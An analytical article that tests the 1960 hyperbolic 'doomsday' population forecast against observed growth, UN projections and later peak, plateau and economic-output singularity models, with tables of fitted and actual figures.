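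### When growth fell below the required rate

The rate this curve required, 0.99 divided by the years left, was 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.9% in 1974, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% at the start of 2020. Averaged over the same periods as the observed rates, the comparison is as follows:

| Period | Observed growth per year | Growth required by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–65 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1965–70 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
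| 1970–75 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1975–80 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1980–85 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 1985–90 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 1990–95 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 1995–2000 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 2000–10 | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 2010–20 | 1.2% | 9.3% |
| 2020–25 | 0.9% | 30% |

In about 1974 or 1975, world population growth fell below the rate required by the 1960 curve, and it never rose above it again. Population itself stayed above the curve until late 1993, nearly twenty years later. In the early 1990s, population was very close to the forecast but was growing only a little more than half as fast as the curve required.

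The delay comes from population's earlier lead. Growth had run about 0.4 percentage points above the required rate during the 1960s, and the low starting point added 7% more. The later shortfall in growth was small at first, so it took years to erase the lead.

Someone applying the growth-rate test at the time would have had less than the full twenty years of warning. The shortfall of 0.2 points in the late 1970s was smaller than the excess of the 1960s, which nobody had treated as a refutation. The figures also come out a few years late, and the UN keeps revising them. A reasonable observer might have become suspicious around 1980 and fairly confident by the late 1980s, when growth had been flat for over a decade and the shortfall was approaching a full point. That is perhaps five to ten years before the levels crossed.

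The figures needed for this comparison were in print by 1977. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, wrote that the population was passing four billion and would reach about 15 billion by 2050 at its present rate, which works out at 1.8% a year. The 1960 curve already required 2.0% and would reach 15 billion in 2014.

A simple hyperbola's singularity date can be calculated from the population growth rate, as with Kremer's rates up to the 1980s. Growth in the 1990s implies a date of about 2063, growth in the 2000s about 2082, and growth in the 2010s about 2101. The rate in the early 2020s implies roughly 2140. The implied date now moves later by about two decades or more every ten years.

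### Other forecasts available around 1960

Constant growth of 1.8% a year matched the observed population more closely than the hyperbola did, except from about 1992 to 1994, when the hyperbola crossed the observed figures. The constant-growth projection stayed within about 3% of the observed population until after 2005 and was almost exactly right in 2000.

This comparison favors the exponential, because it starts from a 1960 population estimate that researchers have since had decades to refine, while the hyperbola starts 7% too low. If both start from the curve's 1960 value of 2.81 billion, the exponential is slightly closer to the actual population through the 1970s, the hyperbola is closer from about 1981 to 1997, and the exponential is closer again from 1998. An exponential with the same start that grows at the curve's 1960 rate of 1.5% is less accurate than the hyperbola until about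 2001.

An exponential can be less accurate than the 1960 curve for forty years or more accurate for nearly all of that period, depending on a difference of 0.3 percentage points in annual growth and 200 million people in the starting population. For forecasts of up to about thirty years, an accurate starting level and current growth rate mattered about as much as deciding whether growth would accelerate. After that, the shape of the curve mattered far more. For 2025, constant growth gives a population 17% too high, while the hyperbola is too high by a factor of 16.

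The UN's 1958 medium projection was about 3.8 billion people for 1975 and 6.3 billion for 2000, with a range of 4.9 to 6.9 billion for 2000. The medium figures were 6% too low for 1975 and 2% too high for 2000. The 1960 hyperbola was 11% too low for 1975 and 14% too high for 2000, slightly above even the UN's high figure. Assuming steady growth between the UN's two dates gives about 5.2 billion for 1990, an error of 3%, compared with 4% for the curve. The UN's medium projection was therefore somewhat more accurate than the 1960 curve for most of the period, and the curve was more accurate only for a few years in the 1990s.

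Other experts made worse forecasts. Von Foerster and colleagues plotted several rival projections on their graph, and RPI's slides cite a 1960 projection that population would level off in 1980. The hyperbola was clearly more accurate than a forecast like that for decades. In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey also expected a plateau, according to the American think tank NCPA. He distinguished three surges in human numbers, which began with toolmaking, farming and the scientific-industrial revolution, and noted that the first two had followed an S-shaped curve. He was right that the third would eventually slow down too, but this was little help in predicting the population of 1975.

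The UN's success in 2000 was also partly luck. Its projection started too low in 1975, at 3.8 billion, and then grew too fast, reaching 6.3 billion in 2000. That required growth of 2.0% a year, when the actual rate was about 1.7%. The two errors partly cancelled, as the hyperbola's did. The UN's errors were smaller, however, and its projection did not include a growth rate that would climb without limit.

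### Why growth left the curve

Growth slowed because of the demographic transition, in which death rates fall and birth rates follow as societies become richer and healthier. While deaths are falling and births have not yet caught up, population grows unusually fast. UN estimates for the world as a whole, rounded here, show both parts:

| Period | Births per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 people | Growth per year |
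|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1950s | 37 | 19 | 1.8% |
| Late 1960s | 34 | 13 | 2.1% |
| Early 2020s | 17 | 8 | 0.9% |

Between the early 1950s and the late 1960s, the annual death rate fell by six per thousand people and the birth rate by three, so population growth sped up. The growth rate peaked at about 2.2% a year in 1963. From the late 1960s to the early 2020s, the death rate fell by another five per thousand, but the birth rate fell by 17, and the growth rate dropped by more than half.

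The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that the early population growth happened because more children survived, not because people started having many more of them. He credited better nutrition, sanitation and an understanding of germs.

Falling death rates could raise population growth only as far as the birth rate. In the early 1950s there were 37 births per thousand people a year, so even with no deaths the world's population would have grown by only 3.7% a year. The curve requires faster growth than that from 2000 onwards. To stay on it until 2026, the world would have needed birth rates to rise well above their 1950s level, and there was no sign in 1960 that they would. This limit comes 25 years before the one set by the length of pregnancy, but growth stopped following the curve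 even earlier, in the 1970s.

That happened because fertility fell. Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb*, a blog post based largely on UN data, cites a drop from more than five children per woman in 1970 to about 2.3 recently. A rate of roughly 2.1 keeps a population constant in the long run. Popular Science lists the usual reasons for the decline. Parents tend to have fewer children once most children survive, and in cities an extra child costs money instead of helping on the farm. Women also gained education, paid work and access to contraception.

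This fits poorly with the coalition theory, which linked better living conditions to faster growth. Living conditions did improve, which at first sped up growth by reducing deaths but then slowed it by reducing births. Von Foerster and colleagues were roughly right about the start of the mechanism, but they treated a relationship that held for part of the transition as permanent.

Population growth responded slowly to the fall in fertility. According to figures in Do the Math, fertility has gone 93% of the way from 5.1 children to the replacement level of 2.1, while the growth rate has gone less than 60% of the way from just over 2% to zero. High fertility in one generation produces many potential parents in the next, so births can stay high even when each couple has fewer children. India's population is still growing although its fertility rate is about 2.0. Moffett described the same effect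 in 1994, when the growth rate had already passed its peak but the population kept growing because so many people in poorer countries were young.

The growth rate also fell unevenly. Do the Math dates the steepest decline to between about 1988 and 2005, when the rate fell from 1.8% to 1.25% a year, then paused for about a decade before falling further to around 0.85%. This explains why the curve could still seem to fit in 1987. The growth rate had fallen from its 1960s peak and then stayed flat for over a decade, but the large drop that put population far below the curve had not begun.

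The forecast could be defended as a warning that worked. If governments and couples halved the birth rate because of such warnings, the curve would have failed for the reason its authors wanted. Some governments did act out of fear of overpopulation. India carried out forced sterilisations between 1975 and 1977, and China introduced its one-child policy in 1979, after pressing couples for a decade to marry later and have fewer children. China was large enough for its falling birth rate to affect the world total in the 1970s.

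But fertility fell in nearly every part of the world, including many countries without coercive policies, and Spears thinks it would probably have fallen in India and China without coercion too. The forces listed above would have operated even if nobody had heard of the forecast for Friday 13 November. Public concern about population may have sped up the spread of contraception, and perhaps the 1960 paper added a little to that concern. But the paper is unlikely to have been a main cause of such a widespread change.

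### Verdicts in 2026

The historian Alan MacEachern judged the predictions "remarkably accurate" until around 1993, halfway to the predicted date, in an article that also appeared as Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). The level test gives almost exactly the same year. "Remarkably accurate" is generous for the 1970s, when the curve was about 10% too low, and the predictions for the years after 1975 look less accurate when judged by growth rate instead of level. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) carried the same article and introduced it with the stronger claim that the equation had predicted population growth better than most experts.

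The economist Javier Birchenall made a similar claim in *Science* itself, in an October 2026 essay titled "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he wrote that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", and that these repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Even the UN's medium projection of 1958 was 6% too low for 1975, but the hyperbolic curve was lower still, so it did not outperform that projection. Birchenall's claim is much more plausible for projections that had population levelling off early, and he may have had mainly those in mind.

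Birchenall argues convincingly that the curve failed because von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of his own time for permanent ones. As an example, he describes an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolates the growth that followed the invention of farming and expects today's population by the year 1000. Growth had therefore already slowed after an earlier long acceleration, but the data used in 1960 could not show this because they started at the time of Christ.

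Joel Cohen, who had given the figure of 5.5 billion in 1992, told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", and that nobody could have known at the time that growth was about to peak. Spears was harsher, telling the magazine that even in 1960 there was no reason to expect such fast growth to continue, and that specialists knew where the growth was coming from.

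The record supports Cohen more than Spears on what people could have foreseen. The UN's demographers understood births and deaths far better than von Foerster did, but they did not expect the slowdown either. Their medium projection had growth rising from about 1.7% a year before 1975 to 2.0% afterwards. Spears is right that nothing in demography supported growth of 4% or 10% a year, so specialists had good grounds to reject the curve for 2010, though their grounds for rejecting it for 1980 were rather weak.

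Popular Science notes that the 1960 paper's optimism about food has held up well. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s, but this did not happen.

Birchenall ended his essay with his own doomsday date. He extended Japan's annual population loss of 0.77% to the whole world and, according to Nautilus, found that the last people would disappear on Tuesday 5 May 3108. At a steady loss of 0.77% a year, however, about two million people would still be alive on that day.

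## Population curves with a peak or plateau in place of infinity

By the 1990s, population was departing from the hyperbola, and anyone who thought the curve described the past well had to explain why. Several researchers kept the curve for earlier centuries and added a term that keeps it finite near the singularity date. The modified curves can therefore be checked against actual population like ordinary forecasts. Their predictions for 2100 range from under 4 billion people to 12 billion.

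### What one extra constant does

The simplest repair adds a number of years, τ (the Greek letter tau), to the simple hyperbola N = K/(t0 − t):

N = K/√((t0 − t)² + τ²)

Centuries before t0, the time remaining is much longer than τ, so the curve nearly matches the old hyperbola. At t0 the time remaining is zero and only the τ term is left under the root, which gives a peak of K/τ. Population then falls along a mirror image of its rise, because the formula squares t0 − t and so gives the same value ten years after t0 as ten years before.

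The hyperbola through 1.0 billion in 1800 and 2.5 billion in 1950, which goes to infinity in 2050, changes as follows (in billions):

| Year | No τ | τ = 10 years | τ = 25 years | τ = 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1950 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.43 | 2.24 |
| 2000 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2050 | infinite | 25 | 10 | 5 |

In 1950 the curves for τ = 10 years and τ = 25 years differ by less than 3%, well within the error of the old population estimates, yet one peaks at 25 billion and the other at 10 billion. τ therefore cannot be estimated well from the data until growth has begun to slow.

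In this formula the population peaks at t0 regardless of τ, but τ sets the height of the peak and the year when the growth rate starts to fall. The growth rate is (t0 − t)/((t0 − t)² + τ²), which peaks τ years before t0, at 1/(2τ). With τ = 25 and t0 = 2050, growth would peak at 2% a year in 2025, so the growth-rate test can reveal a bad fit long before the population is due to peak.

Researchers tried other replacements for the hyperbola after population growth rates began to fall in the 1960s. The review *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* lists delayed logistic curves and sums of several exponential or logistic curves among them. It rates the Russian physicist Sergey Kapitza's proposal as the most insightful.

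### Kapitza's plateau

Kapitza (1992), in *A mathematical model for global population growth*, treated the world's population as a single system and borrowed methods from the physics of many particles. In his 1996 version, τ limits the number of people added each year instead of the population itself:

dN/dt = K/((t0 − t)² + τ²)

Adding up the yearly increases gives

N = (K/τ) arccot((t0 − t)/τ)

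The arccotangent rises from 0 in the distant past to π in the distant future and passes π/2 at t0. Population therefore never falls. It levels off at πK/τ, and at t0 it is half that.

Kapitza preferred the constants K = 186 billion, t0 = 2007 and τ = 42 years, which give a plateau of about 14 billion, with 90% of it reached by 2135. He interpreted τ as roughly the length of a human life and argued that growth would stop for reasons internal to the population, not because resources ran out.

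The formula gives 6.2 billion for 2000, within 1% of today's estimate, and 8.75 billion for 2025, which is 6% too high. That is a good result over thirty years, and far better than the 1960 curve's over the same period. But the UN's projection from the early 1990s gave 8.5 billion for 2025, an error of 3%, and a straight line through the figures then current for 1990 and 1995 reaches 8.6 billion. Both are closer than the formula's result, so the physics behind it did not make the 2025 forecast more accurate.

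The model looks worse on annual growth. In the model, the yearly increase peaks at about 105 million people in 2007, but the actual peak was roughly 93 million, in the late 1980s. For 2020 to 2025, the formula gives an increase of 93 million people a year, compared with an actual increase of 68 million. The gap between the curve and the actual population is therefore widening, and the plateau of 14 billion looks much too high.

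Kapitza's trials show how little the data constrained that plateau. He fitted six finite versions with τ between 25 and 55 years. All six put the 1990 population between 5.1 and 5.3 billion, but their plateaus ranged from 10 to 25 billion.

In a later version, Kapitza moved t0 to 2000, raised τ to 45 years and lowered the plateau to between 10 and 12 billion. His formula sets the population at t0 to half the plateau, so a plateau of 10 billion would require 5 billion people in 2000, when there were over 6 billion. A plateau of 12 billion fits better, giving 6.0 billion for 2000 and 7.9 billion for 2025, though the 2025 figure is 4% too low.

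### Taagepera's ceiling

The political scientist Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, wanted a formula that matched the whole period from the year 400 to the present and then levelled off. He called the result a "tamed quasi-hyperbolic function":

N = A/[ln(B + e^((D − t)/τ))]^M

Long before the date D, the exponential term is enormous and B is negligible. The logarithm undoes the exponential and leaves (D − t)/τ, so the formula reduces to a hyperbola with exponent M. Long after D, the exponential term vanishes and population settles at A/(ln B)^M. Taagepera sets τ at 22.9 years, M at 0.70, D at 1980, A at 3.83 billion and B at 1.28, which gives a ceiling of 10.2 billion, give or take 0.6 billion.

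The hyperbola reaches infinity in 1980 when it is fitted only to estimates from 400 to 1900. Taagepera argues that later dates such as 2026 came from including data after 1900, when growth had already started to depart from the earlier curve. If so, the hyperbola stopped fitting decades before the 1960 forecast appeared.

His reasons for a ceiling are more specific than Kapitza's. Population affects how fast technology improves, technology raises the number of people the Earth can support, up to a maximum set by land, and that number limits population. He could not solve the equations for this loop directly, so he chose the formula for its shape and showed that it approximately fits the loop.

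Taagepera published dated forecasts, and they have held up well so far. He gave 7.62 billion for 2020 and 8.30 billion for 2030. The first was 3.5% too low, and the world reached the second about four years early. Most of that error was already present in 2010, for which his curve gives 6.83 billion, close to the 6.86 billion accepted at the time but below the UN's current 7.02 billion. From 2010 to 2025 his curve grows by 1.04% a year, compared with 1.06% in the UN's current figures.

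Fifteen years is a short test, and steadily slowing growth made this period easy to forecast. The demographers' projections that Taagepera collected averaged 7.70 billion for 2020, which was closer than his own forecast. He also warned that attempts to project an upper limit from early growth can go badly wrong. His function could not reproduce an earlier standstill in population, from about the year 1 to 400. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Two Phases in World Population Growth*, dealt with this by fitting the function separately to two phases of growth over 5,000 years. The second fit makes the history look tidier, but it also means that a ceiling in this model can be temporary, because growth stopped once before and later resumed.

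### Yakovenko's peak in 2030

Yakovenko uses the square-root formula from the start of this section, which he takes from the "avoided crossing" in quantum physics. On his plot of 1/N against time, his curve bends away from the hyperbola's straight line just before reaching zero. He replaces the plain hyperbola with a version that is closer to an exponential in earlier centuries, though this changes little after 1800. With his constants of K = 263 billion, t0 = 2030 and τ = 32 years, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

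He fitted the curve to World Bank figures up to 2023, which are slightly lower than the UN's. The curve gives 8.04 billion for 2023, very close to the World Bank's 8.06 billion, but he had used that figure in the fit.

On the UN's figures, the world population has already passed the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion. The UN's estimate for mid-2025 equals that maximum, and by November 2026 the population was about 8.3 billion and still growing. If the World Bank series kept growing by about 0.85% a year after 2023, it passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025.

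This miss is only 1%, but the error in the growth rate is more serious. The simple formula gives growth of 0.65% a year in 2023 and less than 0.4% in 2026, while the actual rate is still about 0.85%. For the population to peak in 2030, growth would have to fall to zero within four years. There are now about 17 births and 8 deaths per thousand people each year, so births would have to fall by more than half. If the number of women of childbearing age stayed about the same, that would mean a drop from roughly 2.3 children per woman to 1.1.

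The decline after the peak is even less plausible. The curve falls by 2.4 billion people between 2030 and 2062. At the present rate of about 65 million deaths a year, the world would lose only 2.1 billion in that time even if nobody had another child. Deaths will rise as the population ages, but not by nearly enough to produce such a decline with a normal number of births. In an extended version of the model, the population eventually settles at 443 million.

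This fall follows from the symmetry of the formula, and nothing in the data suggests it. The formula also determines the date of the peak. On the plot of 1/N, the repaired curve lies slightly above the straight line for any τ, so the line must pass slightly below the data, which favours an earlier t0. Yakovenko reports that no value of τ fits the figures after 2000 if t0 is 2040 or 2050. This is a good reason to reject those dates within his formula, but a different formula need not peak at t0.

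He rejects Kapitza's version because it requires the annual increase to be greatest at t0. His straight line gives a t0 of 2030, and the increase peaked decades before that. The criticism is fair, but his own curve has its largest annual increase in about 2007, the same year as Kapitza's 1996 model. He also uses Kapitza's arccotangent to fit the carbon dioxide level in the atmosphere, and predicts from the fit that annual emissions will also peak in 2030.

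Yakovenko allows that the decline might come a decade or two later than 2030, a delay he calls tiny on the scale of human history. That is true, but a forecast of 2030 to 2050 is much less informative than a single date. It is also inconsistent with his fit, since he had ruled out 2040 and 2050 himself.

The three forecasts compare as follows, in billions. The figures for Kapitza use his 1996 constants, and those for Yakovenko use his full formula.

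| Year | UN estimate | Kapitza | Taagepera | Yakovenko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2000 | 6.17 | 6.23 | 5.98 | 5.93 |
| 2010 | 7.02 | 7.27 | 6.83 | 6.94 |
| 2020 | 7.89 | 8.29 | 7.62 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 8.23 | 8.75 | 7.97 | 8.13 |
| 2050 | – | 10.5 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| 2100 | – | 12.0 | 10.1 | 3.6 |

All three curves are at least about 10% too high for 1950. Their percentage growth rates also peak too late and too low. The actual rate peaked at about 2.2% in 1963, while Kapitza's peaks at 1.7% in 1989, Taagepera's at 1.6% in 1977 or 1978, and Yakovenko's at 1.6% in 1998. Taagepera attributes the higher rates around 1960 to catching up after the Second World War. The fall in death rates during the demographic transition is a better explanation, because it continued long after the war. A smooth curve with one bend cannot match both a fall in deaths and a later fall in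 births, so it averages them.

Kapitza, Taagepera and Yakovenko also connect their constants to the human life cycle, but in ways that don't agree. Kapitza treats his 42 years as a lifetime, and Taagepera treats his 22.9 years as the time a child takes to reach adulthood. Yakovenko doubles his 32 years to 64 and compares the result with a life span. These matches are weak evidence for the formulas, because almost any value of τ between 20 and 70 years would have matched some stage of life. It is still reasonable to think that a population cannot change its growth much faster than people are born and grow old.

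### One equation for several periods, and the halving by 2064

Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, started from an equation they had developed for the physics of glass. Its growth rate depends exponentially on population:

dN/dt = (N/τ)e^(sN)

When s is positive, growth speeds up as population rises, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. When s is zero, growth is exponential, and when s is negative, growth slows down. The logistic curve and the 1960 hyperbola approximate the equation when sN is small. The physicists therefore describe the equation as the most general population model known.

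To match history, however, the paper gives s a different value in each period: 0.062 from the industrial revolution to the Second World War, 0.072 from 1929 to the 1970s, and −0.032 since about 1970 (with population measured relative to the start of each period). The equation describes the past compactly, but it cannot predict when s will next change. Someone who used it in 1965 would have had a positive s and a singularity date, which the paper puts as early as 2053 if pre-1970 growth were to return.

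The equation has no peak or plateau of its own, even with the current negative value. Growth slows but never stops, and the curve reaches 73.9 billion people in 2260, which the paper calls unsustainable. To get a decline, Zaccone and Trachenko multiply the growth rate by (1 − N/κ), where κ is the number of people the Earth can support. They set κ at 2 billion and assume this limit takes effect today, with over 8 billion people alive. The factor is then about −3, and the population starts to shrink by around 4% a year.

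This is the source of the reports that the world's population will halve by 2064. It is a scenario, because the population halves only if a limit that the world passed about a century ago suddenly starts to apply. The paper suggests a world war, a severe pandemic or abrupt climate change as possible triggers, but does not estimate how likely each is. Zaccone, interviewed by the science journalist Spalding in *Seen Reports That The Global Population Is Set To Halve By 2064?*, called the result a worst-case "stress test" and said he did not consider it the most likely outcome.

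The paper's wording made the misunderstanding easy. Its abstract lists the halving among the model's "predictions for future scenarios", and headlines tend to give the date without the condition, as they did in 1960. The 2064 date also doesn't seem to follow from the paper's own figures. With the paper's constants, the population takes about 30 years to halve, which agrees with the 29 years given in the text. Starting from 2025, it would halve by the mid-2050s. For it to halve in 2064, the limit would have to take effect in about 2035.

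### Growth rates plotted directly

In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, three Polish researchers calculate the growth rate from 206 smoothed estimates of world population, without choosing a population curve in advance. They plot 1 divided by that rate against time, which makes a hyperbola appear as a straight line falling to zero at the singularity date. Their line falls from about 1680 to 1966 and, if extended, would reach zero in 2026. After 1966 it rises, again in a nearly straight line, which they trace back to a starting point in about 1919.

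They call the period since 1966 "reversed criticality", meaning that the growth rate is about 1.1 divided by the number of years since 1919. This gives 2.2% for 1970 and 1.4% for 2000, both close to the actual rates, and 1.0% for 2025, which is a little high. A population that follows this rule grows only slightly faster than a straight line, so the rule largely redescribes the nearly linear growth since the 1970s.

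The method is a continuous form of the growth-rate test, and it dates the break well. But the researchers smoothed the data with hindsight, and a forecaster in 1970 would not have known that the line had turned permanently. Their finding that population has escaped the singularity does not mean that it will stop growing. They do not forecast a peak or a maximum, and if the same rule continued from 8.23 billion in 2025, population would reach about 10.4 billion in 2050 and nearly 15 billion in 2100.

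Bradshaw (2026) also shows how much a forecast depends on the stretch of data used. He fits a version of the logistic curve to two phases of growth. The phase when growth sped up as the population rose implies that the Earth can maintain at most 2.5 billion people. The recent phase, when growth has slowed as the population has risen, gives a population of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. Reaching that from 8.3 billion would take average growth of 0.7% to 1% a year for the next four or five decades. That is roughly today's rate, which has been falling since the 1960s, so the upper figures look too high.

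### What the UN's projection uses

In its 2024 revision, the UN projected a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. Its demographers use the cohort-component method. They start with the number of men and women of each age in every country. For each following year, they move everyone up one year of age, subtract the deaths expected at each age, and add or subtract migrants. They calculate births from the number of women at each childbearing age and the birth rate at that age, then add the newborns at age zero. They add up the countries to get the world total.

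The curves in this section use only the total population. Each would give the same forecast for a country of ten million people in their twenties as for one of ten million pensioners, although the younger country will soon have far more children. The age table also captures the lag between smaller families and slower growth, which the curves miss. It practically rules out a peak in 2030, which looks possible on Yakovenko's graph.

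This information is a large advantage in forecasting the next twenty or thirty years. Everyone who will be over 25 in 2050 is already alive, and death rates usually change slowly. Most of the uncertainty over that period is about how many children people will have.

By the 2080s the advantage is much smaller, because most of the parents will be people not yet born. The UN has to assume a path for each country's fertility, which it bases largely on how fertility has fallen elsewhere. This is also an extrapolation, although it concerns something people can observe and explain. The UN's long-range projection from the early 1990s levelled off at about 11.6 billion. Yakovenko notes that the UN lowered its projections between 2017 and 2022 and moved the peak closer to the present, and he expects further revisions in the same direction. He may well be right, since fertility has often fallen faster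 than demographers assumed. But a peak in the 2060s or 2070s would still be decades later than his, and probably at well over 9 billion people.

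## Dates fitted to world output

The growth rate of world population has fallen by more than half since the 1960s. Growth in gross world product has slowed less, from about 5% a year to between 3% and 4%, because output per person kept rising, so a singularity in output stayed plausible for longer than one in population. Since 2000, curves fitted to output have produced dates from 2005 to the 2070s.

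### Why output rises more steeply than population

World output is population multiplied by output per person, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. For most of history, nearly all growth in output came from population. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) presents a series compiled mainly from the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison. In that series, population grew sixfold between the year 1 and 1820, while output per person rose by only half. Between 1820 and 1973, population grew 3.8-fold and output per person 5.7-fold, so output grew nearly 22-fold.

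In Kremer's simplest model, everyone stays at subsistence and output has the same exponent as population. This changes if population takes time to catch up with technology. In poor societies, population grows faster the further incomes are above subsistence. If the population growth rate is also proportional to population, as on the simple hyperbola, then the surplus per person above subsistence must be proportional to population too. The total surplus is the surplus per person times the number of people, so it is proportional to the square of population. Its exponent is therefore 2, and it grows twice as fast as population.

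In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) illustrates the feedback with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4, because everyone can use an idea at once. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold, to 36. By the same rule, the third generation multiplies output by 49. If technology never improved, output would only double each generation, which is ordinary exponential growth.

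In standard growth models, technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of the size of the economy, which prevents this explosion. Roodman points out that these models produce steady growth because the modeller assumed it.

### Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Johansen and Sornette looked for a single singularity date across population, output and share prices. They used UN population figures for the last two thousand years, the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world output, and six stock indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790.

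They had a theoretical reason to expect a single date. Suppose new technology depends on both existing technology and capital. Technology alone would reach infinity in finite time only if a 1% increase in existing technology raised the yearly additions to it by more than 1%. When capital also contributes to research and grows with output, the two effects add up, and only their sum has to exceed 1%. Technology and capital then go to infinity on the same date, with different exponents.

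The evidence for a shared date was weaker than the theory. For output, they tried 2040, 2050 and 2060, and all three fitted satisfactorily, but they never estimated the date from the data. They also fitted their curve to the logarithm of output instead of output itself, to reduce the effect of inflation. That is a much stronger assumption than ordinary hyperbolic growth, because output grows even faster when its logarithm follows a hyperbola.

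Their table of exponents covers only the stock indices. Yakovenko quotes the values 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for population, but the table gives them for a world stock index, and they seem to correspond to dates from 2040 to 2060. The population fits show a similar trade-off between exponent and date, though.

With the date left free, a plain hyperbola gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P index. Johansen and Sornette considered these dates unreliable and added "log-periodic" oscillations, which are wiggles around the curve that quicken as the date approaches:

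N = A + (t0 − t)^(−k) × [B + C cos(ω ln(t0 − t) + φ)]

The constant ω sets how fast the wiggles shorten. In the best population fit, each lasts about 37% as long as the one before. If one peak came 1,000 years before the singularity, the next would come about 370 years before it, then 137, 51 and 19. Similar patterns occur in materials close to breaking, and Johansen and Sornette had reported them in stock markets before crashes.

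The wiggles cut the typical error of the population fit to about a quarter. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula has seven constants and the series had at most 19 points. It also had a second solution, with a date of 2079. To check the result, Johansen and Sornette removed some of the earliest or latest points and fitted the curve again. Removing early points hardly mattered, but the end of the series did:

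| Population data up to | Fitted singularity date |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 |
| 1980 | 2043 |
| 1990 | 2043 |
| 1998 | 2056 |
| Late 1999 | 2062 |

They set aside the fit to 1970 as discrepant. The estimate of 2052 ± 10 comes from the other seven fits, which gave dates from 2043 to 2062. The ± 10 is therefore the spread between fits to nearly the same data, and is little guide to the chance that the date is right. The table also gives a reason to doubt the date, which they did not draw out. Extending the data by 30 years moved the date 28 years later, so the singularity was hardly getting closer.

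For the Dow they needed an even more complex formula. Its best fit gave 2053, close to the date for population, but another fit that was almost as good gave 2046. The five fits that met their conditions gave dates from 2007 to 2067, and they had rejected most of the others.

The best fit also predicted that the Dow, then at about 11,000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it ended 2025 at about 48,000. The first prediction was a few years early, and the second required the index to more than double in 2026. Johansen and Sornette had warned that the extrapolation would become unreliable closer to the singularity.

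They read the date as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, not as a point where anything would become infinite, and argued that friction and the finite size of the Earth would smooth it out. They counted the peak in population growth around 1970 as part of the change, because the 80 years between the peak and the date are only 4% of the two thousand they studied. But an allowance of 80 years makes the date nearly useless as a forecast. It also means that slower growth supports the theory, although faster growth would have supported it too.

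### A squared hyperbola and the year 2005

Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, fitted an ordinary hyperbola to world population and a squared one to world output, both for the years 1 to 1973. The output curve is

G = 17,355,487/(2005.56 − t)²

where G is gross world product in billions of 1990 dollars. It reaches infinity on Saturday 23 July 2005. Korotayev and Malkov wrote that von Foerster and his co-authors could have predicted this "economic doomsday" if they had had figures for output from the year 1 to 1973.

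Nobody actually predicted this date. The 1960 paper could not have used data up to 1973, and Maddison did not publish his estimates until 2001. Korotayev and Malkov stopped at 1973 because they thought hyperbolic growth had ended about then, so they already knew the date was wrong when they calculated it. They offered the curve as a description of the past, and the date as a joke in the style of the 1960 paper.

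The squared hyperbola also describes output less accurately than its fit suggests. It accounts for 99.86% of the variation, compared with 99.56% for a simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 1987. But output in 1973 was about 200 times what it was in the year 1, so a fit in dollars depends almost entirely on the last few decades of data. The comparison below, in billions of 1990 dollars, uses Roodman's output estimates and the version of the curve in which Korotayev and Malkov rounded the date to 2006.

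| Year | Estimated output | Squared hyperbola | Estimated output above $400 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 4 | 11 |
| 1500 | 274 | 69 | 99 |
| 1820 | 741 | 513 | 324 |
| 1913 | 2,767 | 2,052 | 2,050 |
| 1973 | 16,009 | 16,299 | 14,440 |

For the year 1, the curve gives about a twentieth of the estimated output, or roughly $26 per person a year, which is far below subsistence. The last column shows the surplus, which is estimated output minus Maddison's subsistence income of $400 per person. The curve is usually closer to this surplus than to total output. This agrees with the argument that the surplus should grow as the square of population, but not with the claim that the curve fits total output almost perfectly.

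Korotayev and Malkov also answer an old objection to all such curves, that the world was not one connected society in the year 1. They accept that Tasmania's 4,000 or so inhabitants had no contact with the rest of the world. But most people lived in a belt from the Atlantic to the Pacific, across which crops, livestock, the wheel and ironworking had spread. That makes a shared feedback believable, although it would have been slow because ideas could take centuries to cross Eurasia.

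A squared curve drawn in 1973 would soon have proved wrong. It required growth of 6.1% that year, but output had grown by about 5% a year since 1960, and growth then slowed to 3.1% a year until 1990. The curve was 33% too high by 1980 and 2.6 times actual output by 1990. The 1960 population curve held up much longer because its date was 67 years away, compared with 32 for the squared curve, and because it started below the actual population.

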